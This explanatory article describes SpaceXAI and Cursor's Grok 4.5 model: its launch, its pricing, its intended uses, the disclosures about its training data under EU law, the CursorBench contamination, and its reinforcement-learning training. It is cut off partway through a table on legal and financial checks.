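# Grok 4.5: its training and its use in coding, science, engineering, finance and legal work

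## What is Grok 4.5, and what work was it sold for?

Grok 4.5 is a large language model that SpaceXAI and Cursor released on 8 July 2026. SpaceXAI, the artificial intelligence business of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, makes the Grok models. Cursor makes an AI code editor. The two companies trained Grok 4.5 together and aimed it at businesses more than at people who want a chatbot. They offered it for writing software and other long computer tasks, and in its launch post Cursor also offered it for finance and legal work. Grok 4.6 followed in August 2026, and Grok 4.7 later that year.

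### The companies and the chronology

xAI, the company that developed Grok, changed its owner and its name in the months before Grok 4.5 came out. Musk ran it separately from SpaceX until SpaceX bought it in February 2026, as Fortune reported in *Musk merges SpaceX, xAI ahead of potential IPO* (2026). On 6 July, two days before the launch, xAI announced that it was now SpaceXAI, according to Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026). SpaceXAI is a trading name of XAI LLC, according to a footnote in SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), which describes the model's training, intended use and test results. The card and press reports from July use the two names interchangeably.

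Cursor, whose formal name is Anysphere, partnered with SpaceX in April 2026. It had already trained its own coding models, the Composer series, and said it made the deal because it was short of computing power. The partnership let it train on Colossus, xAI's computing infrastructure. In return, SpaceX could either buy Cursor for $60 billion by the end of the year or pay $10 billion for the collaboration, as SiliconANGLE reported in *SpaceX partners with Cursor on AI training, floats potential $60B acquisition* (2026). In June, a week after its shares began trading, SpaceX said in a regulatory filing that it would buy Cursor and expected to close the deal in the third quarter. WTOP's *SpaceX buys AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026) suggests that Cursor likely appealed to SpaceX because its following among expert software engineers gave Musk's company a new set of customers.

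SpaceX's purchase of Cursor took effect on 14 August, according to Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026), and Cursor confirmed it in its own post. Cursor was therefore still a separate company when Grok 4.5 launched five weeks earlier. Axios' *Musk's SpaceXAI releases new model, Grok 4.5* incorrectly describes it as already acquired, while The Information correctly calls it a "soon-to-be subsidiary". The two companies made their launch claims in separate posts, but SpaceX had already agreed to buy Cursor with its own stock, so neither company counts as an outside check on the other.

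Grok 4.5 launched on 8 July after a round of beta testing, a day earlier than the date Musk had given, which PYMNTS reported in *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model* (2026) as Thursday 9 July. Customers in the European Union had to wait. Their date is usually given as 14 July, which comes from xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), the form on training data that EU law requires from providers of general-purpose AI models. But xAI dated that form 8 July, so the 14th was only a planned date. SpaceXAI's *Release Notes* record that the console through which developers reach the model opened to EU users on 17 July, which is therefore the better date for developers. Some other product may have opened to Europeans on the 14th.

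Grok 4.6 was released on 12 August, about five weeks after Grok 4.5. SpaceXAI's updated EU form, *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), describes it as a fine-tuning of Grok 4.5, meaning further training of the same model. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 61 points on its index of general ability, 5 more than Grok 4.5. Grok 4.7 was a bigger change, with a new and larger base model and a longer final stage of training weighted towards problems that take many hours (Cursor, *Introducing Grok 4.7*). For anyone choosing a model in late 2026, the July results for Grok 4.5 therefore describe a model two releases behind.

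### Some terms

Language models read and write in tokens, units of text that are often only part of a word, and developers charge by the token.

SpaceXAI lists four stages of training for Grok 4.5: pretraining, midtraining, supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a model learns to predict text from a broad collection of data. Midtraining continues this on narrower data chosen by the developers. The last two stages teach the model to do tasks. In supervised finetuning, the developers show it worked examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a person or a program grades the attempt, and the training procedure makes behaviour that earned good grades more likely.

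An agent is a language model working in a loop. Given a goal, it writes a command, such as one to open a file or run a test, receives the result, and writes the next command, until the job is finished. The harness is the software that runs this loop, carrying out the commands and returning the results to the model. A long task, which the companies call "long-running" or "long-horizon", takes an agent many steps, each depending on earlier ones, often over hours.

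A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, graded in a fixed way so that people can compare models. The most common score in coding is pass@1, the share of tasks a model solves on its first attempt. Grok 4.5 scored 62% pass@1 on DeepSWE 1.0, a test in which agents resolve reported issues in existing software projects. The score doesn't measure how close the model came to solving the other 38%.

Such a score depends on both the model and its harness. For the DeepSWE 1.0 figure, each model ran in its own developer's harness, and Grok 4.5 scored higher than Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which scored 55.8%. For version 1.1, Datacurve, which created the test, ran the models in a single harness called mini-swe-agent, and Opus 4.8 scored 59% to Grok 4.5's 53%. The test had also changed, so we can't attribute the reversal to the harness alone, but it is a reason to check how a tester ran each model before comparing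 scores.

Scores also come with an effort setting, which controls how much reasoning a model writes out before and between its actions. Grok 4.5 has three settings, low, medium and high, and uses high by default. The "xhigh" and "max" labels beside rival models in the same charts are settings that those models' developers offer. "High" may not mean the same amount of reasoning for two companies' models. Settings can also differ between versions of Grok, and AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, lists an "xhigh" for Grok 4.6 that Grok 4.5 never had. More effort usually costs more. OpenAI tells its customers that a higher setting leaves the price of a token unchanged but can change how many tokens a request uses.

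### Who promised what

SpaceXAI sold Grok 4.5 for "coding, agentic tasks, and knowledge work" in *Introducing Grok 4.5* (2026). Knowledge work here means professional work that produces a document, an analysis, a spreadsheet or a presentation. SpaceXAI's examples were Excel models with several linked sheets, PowerPoint diagrams and prose in Word. As evidence of the model's skill at office work, the company also claimed first place on a legal benchmark from Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers. The announcement does not use the terms "finance" or "data science".

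In *Introducing Grok 4.5*, Cursor called Grok 4.5 the first model it had built for more than software engineering. The company said the model could handle difficult, long-running tasks in software engineering, "data science, finance, legal work", or anything else people do on a computer.

| Kind of work | SpaceXAI at launch | Cursor at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Yes, as coding and "real engineering tasks" | Yes |
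| Long tasks with tools | Yes, as "agentic tasks" | Yes, as "long-running tasks" |
| Excel, PowerPoint and Word | Yes, with examples | Not by name |
| Data science | No | Yes |
| Law | Only through a benchmark result | Yes |
| Finance | No | Yes |

At launch, both companies said they had trained the model on science, but neither listed science among the jobs it was for. SpaceXAI came closest to doing so six days later in the model card, where it included help with scientific breakthroughs among the uses it hopes to preserve, along with faster engineering work, more secure infrastructure and AI research. The card also contains test results in circuit design, 3D modelling and banking. The banking test is the nearest SpaceXAI comes to a claim about finance, but Artificial Analysis, which ran it, describes it as customer service with tools, which is quite different from valuing a company. SpaceXAI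 pitched the model even more narrowly to developers. Its documentation page, *Grok 4.5*, introduces a coding model for "agentic software, engineering, and workflow tasks".

In a post that Axios quoted, Musk called Grok 4.5 an "Opus-class model", but faster and cheaper. The Information reported that he put it level with Opus 4.7, which was not Anthropic's latest Opus. Axios noted at the time that SpaceXAI did not claim to beat the largest and newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

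Some reporters kept to SpaceXAI's words. The title of Reuters' *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5 model for coding, agentic tasks* (2026), for example, fairly describes what the company had announced. Others combined SpaceXAI's post with Cursor's. Quartz (2026) wrote that SpaceXAI said the model "also supports finance and legal work", and gave the Excel models and PowerPoint slides as examples. Cursor had named those fields and SpaceXAI had named those file types, but neither company had linked them. In the trade magazine *Canadian Lawyer*, *SpaceXAI collaborates with AI coding startup on legal-focused artificial intelligence model* (So, 2026) drew on Bloomberg's report and Cursor's post, and its headline focused on legal work, one item in Cursor's list.

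Quartz's sentence makes the broad claim about finance look as if the narrow one about spreadsheets supported it. A buyer can check in an afternoon whether the model builds a working spreadsheet with formulas across several sheets, but a tidy workbook is weak evidence that the analysis inside it is right. "Finance" is a whole industry, and Cursor did not say which of its tasks it meant or how well the model should do them. Merging the claims is still defensible, because the companies released the model jointly and were about to have the same owner, so a customer could reasonably take either post as a statement from both.

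### Products and prices

At launch, customers could use Grok 4.5 in Grok Build, in Cursor and through SpaceXAI's API. Grok Build, SpaceXAI's coding agent, runs in a terminal (a text window for typing commands) and had been in beta since May; Grok 4.5 became its default model. Cursor offered the model on every subscription plan, and the API let other companies' software send requests to it. By mid-July Grok 4.5 was also the default in SpaceXAI's add-ins for Word, PowerPoint and Excel, and customers could reach it through intermediaries such as OpenRouter, Snowflake and Databricks. On 28 July GitHub (2026) began adding it to Copilot, its own coding assistant, and named exploration and time-sensitive coding as good uses for it. SpaceXAI wrote in the model card that it would add the model to its consumer web and mobile apps, and to the social network X, "at a later date".

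Grok 4.5's basic API price is $2 per million input tokens (the text the customer sends) and $6 per million output tokens (the text the model writes). Axios compared this with $5 and $25 for Opus 4.8. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cost less for input, at $1, and the same for output, at $6.

SpaceXAI argued that the model also needs fewer tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, another test of software repair, it reported an average of 15,954 output tokens per task for Grok 4.5 and 67,020 for Opus 4.8 at its "max" setting. At list prices, the output for each task would cost about 10 cents with Grok 4.5 and $1.68 with Opus 4.8. This comparison leaves out input tokens, which can make up most of an agent's bill, and Opus 4.8 solved more of the tasks (69.2% against 64.7%), but the gap is large even with generous allowance for both.

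Long tasks cost more than the headline price suggests. Grok 4.5 can take in up to 500,000 tokens at once, but the rates of $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens apply only to requests below 200,000 tokens. The developer Osmani pointed out in a note on the launch that the rates double to $4 and $12 from there, and that agents working on large codebases spend much of their time in the upper tier. The higher rates apply to the whole request, not just the tokens above the threshold. Tech Dev Notes logged this rule in *xAI Docs* (2026) when SpaceXAI added it to its price tables on 14 July. A request with 150,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens costs 33 cents. Raising the input by two-thirds, to 250,000 tokens, more than triples the cost to $1.06.

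However, SpaceXAI discounts repeated input. An agent's harness sends much of the same history back to the model at every step, and SpaceXAI charges 30 cents per million tokens for input that its servers have kept from an earlier request. An agent that takes fifty steps with a history of 100,000 tokens sends five million tokens of input. That costs $10 at the full rate, or $1.50 if all of it qualifies for the discount. In practice, not quite all of it does, because each step adds new input.

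Cursor sells a fast version of Grok 4.5 at $4 for input and $18 for output, which are two and three times the basic prices. API customers can instead pay for priority in the queue, at double the standard rate according to the answers for buyers on AWS. Grok 4.6 has the same basic prices as Grok 4.5, $2 for input and $6 for output, though its discounted input price rose to 50 cents. Cursor offers Grok 4.7 at the same price as Grok 4.6.

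### The limit in the model card

SpaceXAI published the model card on 14 July and revised it on the 20th. The company wrote in the card's section on intended use that Grok 4.5 is "not intended for autonomous high-stakes decision-making" in fields such as medicine, law and finance, or in safety-critical systems, without appropriate human oversight and validation by an expert in the field. Cursor had recommended the model for law and finance, among other fields, six days before the card was published. Neither company's launch post included such a condition.

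Read strictly, the two statements are compatible, because the card sets a condition on decisions, and most of the work Cursor and SpaceXAI advertised is preparation for decisions that someone else makes. An analyst who has an agent build a valuation model, then checks the formulas and approves the result, is using Grok 4.5 as SpaceXAI intends, but a lender that lets the agent approve loans without human review is not. Many cases between these two are unclear, because SpaceXAI does not define "high-stakes" or say what oversight is appropriate. It also writes in the same card that it does not restrict any legitimate use of the model, so customers have to apply the limit themselves.

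The limit does conflict with the marketing on cost, because low token prices don't reduce the cost of expert review. The appeal of an agent that works for hours is that nobody has to watch it, but the card calls for an expert to check its output whenever the stakes are high. In software, automated tests can do some of that checking. Contract reviews and valuations seldom come with such tests, so a professional has to spend time checking them, and there may be more to check the longer the agent has worked.

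An Ontario case described by So shows what happens without the check. Earlier in 2026, before Grok 4.5 was released, a lawyer used Grok to research and draft documents for a tribunal of the Law Society, hoping to have the suspension of his own licence lifted or changed. The documents were full of errors in citations, links and the application of the tribunal's rules, and the lawyer had not verified them. He was a trained professional and in charge of the work throughout, so a rule requiring only a qualified human somewhere in the process would have let those documents through.

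## What did the companies say about its training data?

SpaceXAI and Cursor described Grok 4.5's training data in four documents: each company's launch post, SpaceXAI's model card, and the EU form on training data, which carries SpaceXAI's old name, xAI. These documents describe the kinds of material the companies used, but not how much of each.

In its announcement, SpaceXAI listed data in "coding, science, engineering, and math". Cursor wrote that training included trillions of tokens of Cursor data. It also said the mix was deliberately broader than for Composer 2.5, its previous coding model, with the addition of STEM tasks, research papers and "other knowledge work". In the model card, SpaceXAI divided the data by origin into publicly available data, data it generated internally, and other data for which it says it has secured the necessary rights. xAI gave the most detail in the EU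 form, whose questions are set by law.

| Field | SpaceXAI's announcement | Cursor's post | SpaceXAI's model card | xAI's EU form, 8 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | "coding" | Codebases, and records of people and agents working on them | Cursor "workflow data" | "source code" |
| Science | Yes | STEM tasks, research papers | – | "scientific text" |
| Engineering | Yes | Within STEM tasks | – | Patent and technical databases |
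| Mathematics | Yes | Within STEM tasks | – | – |
| Law | – | – | – | "legal and official documents" |
| Finance | – | – | – | – |
| Other office work | – | "other knowledge work" | – | – |

A dash means only that the company did not name the field. Neither company said in any of the four documents what share of the training data any field made up, so the descriptions would fit a model trained mostly on code about as well as one trained mostly on ordinary web pages.

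### How SpaceXAI filtered the data

SpaceXAI wrote that it "invested heavily" in deduplication, quality scoring and "domain-focused selection". It did not explain these steps, but all three are common practice.

Deduplication removes copies from the training data. A program looks for exact copies of files and usually near matches too, such as two versions of a news story or software projects that contain the same borrowed library. Without this step, some training time goes to repeated text, and the model is more likely to memorise that text word for word.

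In quality scoring, developers rate each document, then drop the low-rated ones or use the high-rated ones more often. The ratings often come from a small model trained on examples of text its makers consider good. The choice of examples matters because a model trained to rate textbooks highly might rate a terse but accurate court filing too low to keep.

Selecting training data to focus on particular domains changes the balance between subjects. Developers who want a stronger coding model can add more code, repeat the code they have, or cut back on other data.

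The three steps can together change the mix of training data substantially, as an invented example shows. A developer starts with 700 general web pages, 250 code files and 50 research papers. Deduplication removes 150 web pages and 100 code files. Quality scoring removes another 250 web pages and 10 code files, which leaves 300 web pages, 140 code files and 50 papers. If the developer then uses every code file and paper twice, code rises from 25% of the original collection to 41% of the training data, and research papers rise from 5% to 15%, even though the developer has collected no new documents. We therefore couldn't work out what Grok 4.5 mostly learned from, even with a complete list of its sources.

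Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models grades AI developers on how much they disclose. Its *xAI Transparency Report* of December 2025, which predates Grok 4.5, gave xAI zero on all twenty indicators about data. The graders' example of a full answer on data processing has six steps, including removing any overlap between the training data and the tests. SpaceXAI's three steps do not include that one, which matters for the CursorBench episode below. The July documents improve on xAI's score of zero, since SpaceXAI has now disclosed its general methods of acquiring data and the name of its web crawler. They would still fall short on the size of the data, which the graders want to one significant figure, and on the breakdown by subject, for which the graders' example is a list of percentages.

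### The law behind the EU form

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content it used for training. The summary is mainly meant to help people with a legal interest in that content, especially copyright holders, exercise their rights. According to the European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025), providers must complete the template before they place a model on the EU market.

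The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers every stage of training, from pretraining to the final fine-tuning, but doesn't require providers to reveal the exact mix of sources. They give the size of the data only by ticking one of three very broad ranges. The Commission limited these requirements to protect trade secrets, including the precise way a company curates its data. So xAI broke no rule by leaving out the shares of code, legal and financial data.

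The duty to publish a summary of training content has applied since 2 August 2025, but the EU's AI Office could enforce it only from 2 August 2026 (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*). Their exhaustive search found only five published summaries as of 12 January 2026. xAI therefore deserves some credit for publishing one on the day of the launch, 25 days before the AI Office could penalise it for not doing so. Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office can check whether a provider filled in the form correctly, but will not check the training data work by work.

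### What xAI put in the form

xAI ticked the top range for text, which is more than 10 trillion tokens. The range has no upper limit, so the true figure could be 11 trillion or several times that. xAI also ticked the top ranges for images (more than a billion) and for audio and video (more than a million hours each), although Grok 4.5 produces only text.

xAI gave "publicly available sources from the Internet" as the main source. Its own web crawler collected pages from January 2024 to June 2026. Among the types of text it named scientific text, legal and official documents, social media posts and source code.

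The form also covers material that is not public. xAI reported commercial licences with rightsholders for text and images, but not for audio or video. It obtained other private data sets from third parties and described them only as "spanning a diverse set of domains and contexts". It trained on users' conversations with Grok, subject to their privacy settings and opt-outs. It also used synthetic data (text, images, audio or video generated by AI) from Grok and some internal models. xAI and outside parties created new data to improve the model on "a wide variety of tasks".

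In two places on the form, xAI seems to have written less than the European Commission wanted. The Commission asks for a list of the large public data sets, but xAI named none and gave only the general sentence about the internet. The Commission also asks about the websites the crawler visited, and explains in a footnote to its notice that it wants domain names, in the form "example.com", for the top 10% of domains by amount of content. xAI gave categories instead, such as research repositories, patent and technical databases, and "legal/government resources". The Commission does ask for this list "in a summarised narrative form", and xAI could argue that categories are a summary. But a publisher can't tell from a category whether xAI copied its site. Blankvoort and colleagues would count unclear or ambiguous answers like these against a summary's quality.

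xAI answered "No" when the form asked whether it had signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, which includes commitments on copyright. EU law lets companies copy works for text and data mining unless the rightsholder has reserved that right, and the question concerns promises to respect such reservations. The code is voluntary, so not signing it is no offence. xAI wrote that it "respects opt-out signals", and its one example was users of X who have opted out of training. It did not mention website owners.

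### The version for Grok 4.6

xAI filled in the form again on 12 August, when it released Grok 4.6, and kept the old title. The ranges, the crawling dates and the "No" on the Code of Practice are the same, but several answers are fuller:

- The social media posts, images and videos in the July form now come explicitly from X.
- Grok 4.3 appears by name as a source of synthetic data, and the other models' output served purposes such as reasoning, coding and safety.
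- Employees and "tutors", the company's term for people who help train its models, wrote data where suitable material did not exist.
- The company uses the US government's list of notorious piracy markets as a signal when deciding which websites to exclude.
- It respects instructions that crawled web pages should not be used for training, the point missing in July.

The new form's summary of crawled websites no longer lists patent databases and legal resources, and now uses broader phrases such as "government and institutional resources". The form still includes legal and official documents among the types of text, so this looks like a change in wording rather than in the data.

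The August form came ten days after the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. That may explain the extra detail, although a new model would have called for an update anyway.

xAI has resisted a similar duty in California. A state law known as AB 2013 requires developers to publish a summary on twelve topics, including who owns or supplied the data sets and roughly how many data points they contain. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, describes xAI's challenge to it. The company argues that the law compels speech in breach of the First Amendment and that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what to collect. California's lawyers reply that the law asks for high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish. A district judge refused in March to block the law temporarily,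 the appeal court heard the case on 18 November, and it had published no decision ten days later. xAI's argument has some force where proportions and suppliers are concerned. It has much less for Cursor's data, which both Musk and Cursor had advertised before or at the launch.

### What Cursor's data is and when the companies added it

The Cursor data is the most distinctive part of Grok 4.5's training data. Cursor described it as capturing a wide range of "user interactions with codebases and software tools". It includes existing software as well as records of developers working with agents. These records can show how the work got done, whereas public code mostly shows the finished result. Cursor has published no sample, but a record might contain the developer's request, the files the agent opened, its first attempt, the test that failed and the correction. Such data is well suited to training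 a model to work as an agent, and few companies have much of it.

The companies' statements agree fairly well on when the Cursor data went in. On 25 May, in a post reproduced by the website Backlist, Musk wrote that a base model called V9-Medium had finished training and that "a lot of Cursor data" had gone in during "supplementary training", with more to come. He added that fine-tuning was under way and reinforcement learning would start within days. Musk did not use the name Grok 4.5, but the timing leaves little doubt that this was the model. In its forum announcement, *Grok 4.5 is now available!*, Cursor described a newly pretrained model whose training "then continued on trillions of tokens of Cursor data". SpaceXAI mentioned the data only in a footnote to the model card, as "supplemental training using anonymized Cursor workflow data" to improve coding and agentic performance.

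All three accounts put most of the Cursor data after the main pretraining, and Musk's puts it before fine-tuning. That timing matches the stage SpaceXAI calls midtraining elsewhere in the card, though the company does not make the connection. Musk's "more to come" could mean that some of the data was added later.

We can't work out what share of the training data came from Cursor. "Trillions" means at least two trillion tokens. The total on the EU form should include them, because it covers all sources, but it is given only as "more than 10 trillion". Two trillion tokens would be 18% of 11 trillion but 5% of 40 trillion. Because the Cursor data came late in training, it may have influenced the model's behavior more than its share of the tokens suggests.

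The word "anonymized" comes from SpaceXAI. Cursor did not use it in its post, and neither company explained the term. Removing names and email addresses from a record is fairly easy, but a company's private code can still identify the company through its product names or the way its systems are connected.

### Whose code Cursor could use

Cursor does not train on the data of users who have turned on a setting called Privacy Mode. When it is off, the company may store and use their code, prompts and actions in the editor to "train our models", according to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* as it stood in June 2026. For teams the setting is on by default, and administrators can stop members from switching it off, according to Cursor's help page *Privacy and data*. Cursor has also said that more than half of its users have Privacy Mode on, a figure that a user quoted in *Grok-Code-Fast-1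 Data Retention/Training Policy (Free Period)*, a forum thread about an earlier Grok coding model.

If Cursor followed these rules, the user data in Grok 4.5 came from the minority of users who had Privacy Mode off, and probably more from individual developers than from companies. In another thread, *Share your Thoughts on Grok 4.5!*, one user reported switching Privacy Mode off to help improve future versions of Grok and Composer. Another wanted to do the same for personal projects but not for work, and regretted that Privacy Mode couldn't be set separately for each project.

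It is less clear whether those users had agreed to help train another company's model. In February 2026, Cursor's entry in the app directory of Slack, a workplace chat service, said that data from users with Privacy Mode off might be used to improve Cursor's product, but promised it was "never for third-party training". Cursor made its deal with SpaceX in April, though SpaceX did not own Cursor until August. *Four months before the deal closed, the data was already moving*, a post on the personal blog onyxdigital about SpaceX's filings, reports that the agreement provided for the two companies to improve existing models, including Grok, and develop new ones together.

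Cursor can argue that Grok 4.5 is one of its own models because it jointly trained it, and it does call Grok 4.5 "our most intelligent model". But SpaceXAI also sells the model under its own brand, through its own API, to customers with no connection to Cursor. A developer who read "never for third-party training" in the app directory in February would have reason to be surprised. However, a directory entry is not a contract, and Cursor's full privacy policy may have allowed broader use of the data.

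Cursor changed its data page on 15 July, a week after the launch, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks such policies. The June version had a sentence about sharing data with model providers, with a footnote promising that prompts and usage data from accounts created before 15 October 2025 would not go to them. Cursor removed both and added SpaceXAI to the providers whose documentation it tells users to read. The footnote applied when a user picked a provider's model in the editor, so it does not show whether data from older accounts was used to train Grok 4.5.

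onyxdigital found nothing in the filings to show what the trillions of tokens contained, whether data from enterprise customers was among them, or whether users could opt out of the joint training in particular. The blogger put these questions to both companies. Cursor's later assurances do not answer them. A staff member, Colin, wrote in the *Share your Thoughts on Grok 4.5!* thread that Privacy Mode works for Grok 4.5 as it does for any other model, which tells people what happens to their code when they use the model now, and not whose code trained it.

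In July, a security researcher found that Grok Build, SpaceXAI's own coding agent, was uploading far more of customers' code than its tasks required, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). SpaceXAI promised to delete all the user data uploaded until then. The incident is not evidence about the data used to train Grok 4.5. Cursor says that Grok Build is not part of its product. Privacy Mode in Cursor's editor does not extend to Grok Build, so customers have a reason to check each product's settings separately.

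### Where Cursor's data belongs in the EU form

xAI did not name Cursor anywhere in the July form, so we can only infer where it counted the data. The likeliest place is the heading for private data sets from other third parties, because Cursor was still a separate company. The heading for licensed data is a worse fit. It covers agreements with rightsholders or their representatives, and Cursor is not obviously either of those for code that its users wrote. The heading for user data covers the provider's own products, which did not yet include Cursor's editor. xAI could also have used the last, catch-all heading, where it mentions data that "xAI and third parties create".

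If the Cursor data belongs under the third-party heading, xAI's answer there is hard to defend. The European Commission requires providers to list such data sets if they are publicly known, and xAI wrote "Not applicable". But Musk had told the public about the Cursor data in May, and Cursor announced it on the day xAI dated the form. xAI might reply that a data set is not "publicly known" if people know that it exists but not what it contains. That distinction seems weak for a form meant to provide transparency, but the Commission's wording leaves room for it.

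In the August form, xAI named "anonymized Cursor workflow data", but only as part of the extra training that turned Grok 4.5 into Grok 4.6. It mentioned the data in the general description, not under any of the source headings. Someone who read only the EU forms would conclude that Cursor's data was first used to train Grok 4.6, but SpaceXAI's model card contradicts this.

### Did the data include law and finance?

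xAI listed "legal and official documents" among its pretraining text, and legal and government websites among those it crawled. Public legal text would normally include statutes, regulations and court decisions. A model can use these to learn legal vocabulary, many legal rules and how judges reason. But most of what lawyers produce for clients is confidential, including contract drafts, memos and comments on the other side's changes. xAI may have obtained some of this material from its unnamed third parties, but it has published nothing that shows it did.

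The companies did not name financial data in any of the four documents, although Cursor recommended the model for finance. A crawl of this size would still almost certainly have picked up many company reports and central bank publications, which are on the public web. "Official documents" could cover regulatory filings, and Cursor's "other knowledge work" could include financial analysis, but these are guesses about broad labels. A bank could not learn from these documents whether the model had trained on market data, analysts' spreadsheets or loan files.

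The evidence for software is much stronger than for law or finance, because both companies named Cursor's data as a source, and Cursor also described what it contains and gave a rough amount. The published account of the training data includes a category for law but no amount, and it has no category for finance. Claims about Grok 4.5's skill in finance therefore have to rest on its test results.

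### A January cutoff and data from June

SpaceXAI gives January 2026 as the pretraining cutoff in the model card, while xAI wrote in the EU form that it collected data up to June 2026. Both can be true, because the EU form covers all stages of training. Musk's post shows that fine-tuning was still going on in late May and reinforcement learning had not yet begun, so the June data must have entered in one of those later stages.

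The same explanation works for the crawler, which ran until June. The base model was finished by 25 May, so pages the crawler fetched in its last weeks came too late to be included. SpaceXAI has not said what it did with those pages.

January is the safer date to go by. Grok 4.5 may have some information from the spring of 2026, but it is likely to be patchy because the later stages of training mainly teach a model how to do tasks. If a tax rule or software library changed in March, it is better to give the model the new text or let it search for it. xAI also wrote that the model is "continuously refined on new data" after June, but did not say how often or with what data.

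### How Cursor's own code got into the training

Cursor did not publish a score for Grok 4.5 on CursorBench, its own coding benchmark. In a footnote to its launch post, Cursor explained that an earlier snapshot of its product's source code had accidentally ended up in the training data, which gave Grok 4.5 an advantage on the test. Cursor said the exact effect was unclear and did not explain how the accident happened.

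Researchers call this contamination. A benchmark is supposed to measure how a model handles unfamiliar problems. The advantage Cursor describes implies that at least some CursorBench tasks depend on Cursor's own code. A model trained on that code would start with information about where things are and how the parts fit together. The snapshot may even have included some of the solutions, depending on how old it was.

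Cursor was right to leave out the scores, and it disclosed a mistake that outsiders would have struggled to discover. The filtering missed Cursor's own source code, which the company presumably knows better than any other material in the collection. This is a good reason to give more weight to tests whose tasks are private or newer than the training data, though it doesn't show that other benchmarks leaked too.

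Cursor wrote that it had removed the snapshot from the data for future models and was working on a larger update to CursorBench. But SpaceXAI built Grok 4.6 by further training Grok 4.5, which had already been trained on the snapshot, so Grok 4.6 probably inherited some of the advantage. Grok 4.7 has a new base model, so it is the first release in which the removal could take full effect.

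## How was it trained to carry out long tasks?

Cursor's data contained examples of how developers and agents had worked, but no feedback on whether Grok 4.5's own attempts succeeded. The model got that feedback in the last stage of training, reinforcement learning. SpaceXAI and Cursor described this stage in a few paragraphs and did not publish the algorithm. The best guide to what they probably did is a detailed account Cursor had already published of how it trained an earlier coding model, Composer 2.

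### From an attempt to an update

Reinforcement learning starts with an environment, which is a task together with its files, its tools and a way to check the result. For a coding task, this might be a copy of a software project with a bug in it, a terminal, and tests that fail until the model fixes the bug. The model makes several separate attempts, called rollouts. They differ because the model picks each token partly at random, so one attempt may open the right file at once while another spends an hour on the wrong one. A program or another model then grades each attempt. The training software uses the grades to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the actions in the better attempts become more likely. Then it moves on to another task.

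SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.5 on "hundreds of thousands of tasks", centred on multi-step software engineering and other technical work, with both automated and model-based grading. In the model card, SpaceXAI also mentions "human and synthetic reward signals", so people's judgments played some part, but the company does not say which tasks they affected.

Reinforcement learning began in late May at the earliest, so the model had at most about six weeks of it before release. Staff at SpaceX and Tesla were testing the model during that time, and Musk said reinforcement learning was still steadily improving it, according to Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla*.

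The companies have not disclosed how they turned grades into updates. A common method, used here only as an illustration, compares each attempt with the average for its group. Suppose the model attempts a task eight times, scoring 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. If two attempts succeed, the average is 0.25. Each success is 0.75 above the average and each failure is 0.25 below it, so the update makes the actions in the successes a good deal more likely and those in the failures slightly less likely. If all eight succeed, every score equals the average, and the model learns nothing from that task, however much computing the attempts used.

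### Tasks that the best models fail

This arithmetic explains why Cursor wanted hard tasks, since models learn nothing new from problems that have become routine. The company wrote that it had to design many of the problems to be so difficult that even frontier models, the most capable of the day, fail at them.

But the model learns as little from eight failures as from eight successes, because again no attempt differs from the average. If the model solves a task once in twenty tries, about a third of its groups of eight will contain at least one success. If it solves the task once in a hundred tries, only about 8% will. So the useful tasks are ones the model usually fails but sometimes solves, unless the grader gives partial credit for unfinished work. Cursor does not say whether the grader gave partial credit.

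The right level of difficulty also rises as the model improves. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, Cursor's post about the coding model it released in May, describes how the model began to get most of its training problems right, so Cursor selected and created harder tasks during the run. It used 25 times as many synthetic tasks, meaning tasks made by software, as it had for Composer 2.

### Agents that build the tasks

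Hard tasks take a lot of work to make by hand. For Grok 4.5, Cursor built a system in which engineers specify a problem and how to verify a solution. Large groups of agents then build, test and refine the environment. Cursor described this system as one way it used its previous model to speed up work on the next. It also wrote that some of the environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build, but it gave no example or count, so we can't check the estimate.

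Composer 2.5's training used the same idea on a smaller scale. An agent receives a real software project with a large set of tests and deletes a feature, leaving the rest of the program working. The model in training then has to rewrite the feature, and the original tests check the result. The method takes little extra work because the project's developers have already written the solution and the tests. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, points out that Cursor did not disclose which model generated the tasks.

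Running the environments also takes a lot of computing infrastructure. When training Composer 2, the Cursor Research Team gave each attempt its own virtual machine, a simulated computer with a full set of development tools and a browser (*Composer 2 Technical Report*, 2026). Each cluster could start more than 500 of these machines a second. The team also trained the model with close copies of the tools in Cursor's own product, so that it would practise under the conditions it would later work in.

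The division of labour in the Grok 4.5 system makes sense because the engineers still define success, which is the most important part. But if agents write the detailed checks, they may overlook the same errors that the model in training makes, especially if the two models are closely related. A person who reviews only the specification would not notice these gaps in the checks.

### Which legal and financial work can a program check?

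Software suits this kind of training because a program can run the tests and return a grade in minutes. Some legal and financial work has similar checks, but usually for only part of the job.

| Work | A program can check | A person or a model has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Valuing a company | The formulas run, the balance sheet balances and the result follows from the inputs | Whether the growth forecast is reasonable |
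| Reconciling accounts | Each payment matches an entry in the ledger | Whether an unmatched payment looks suspicious |
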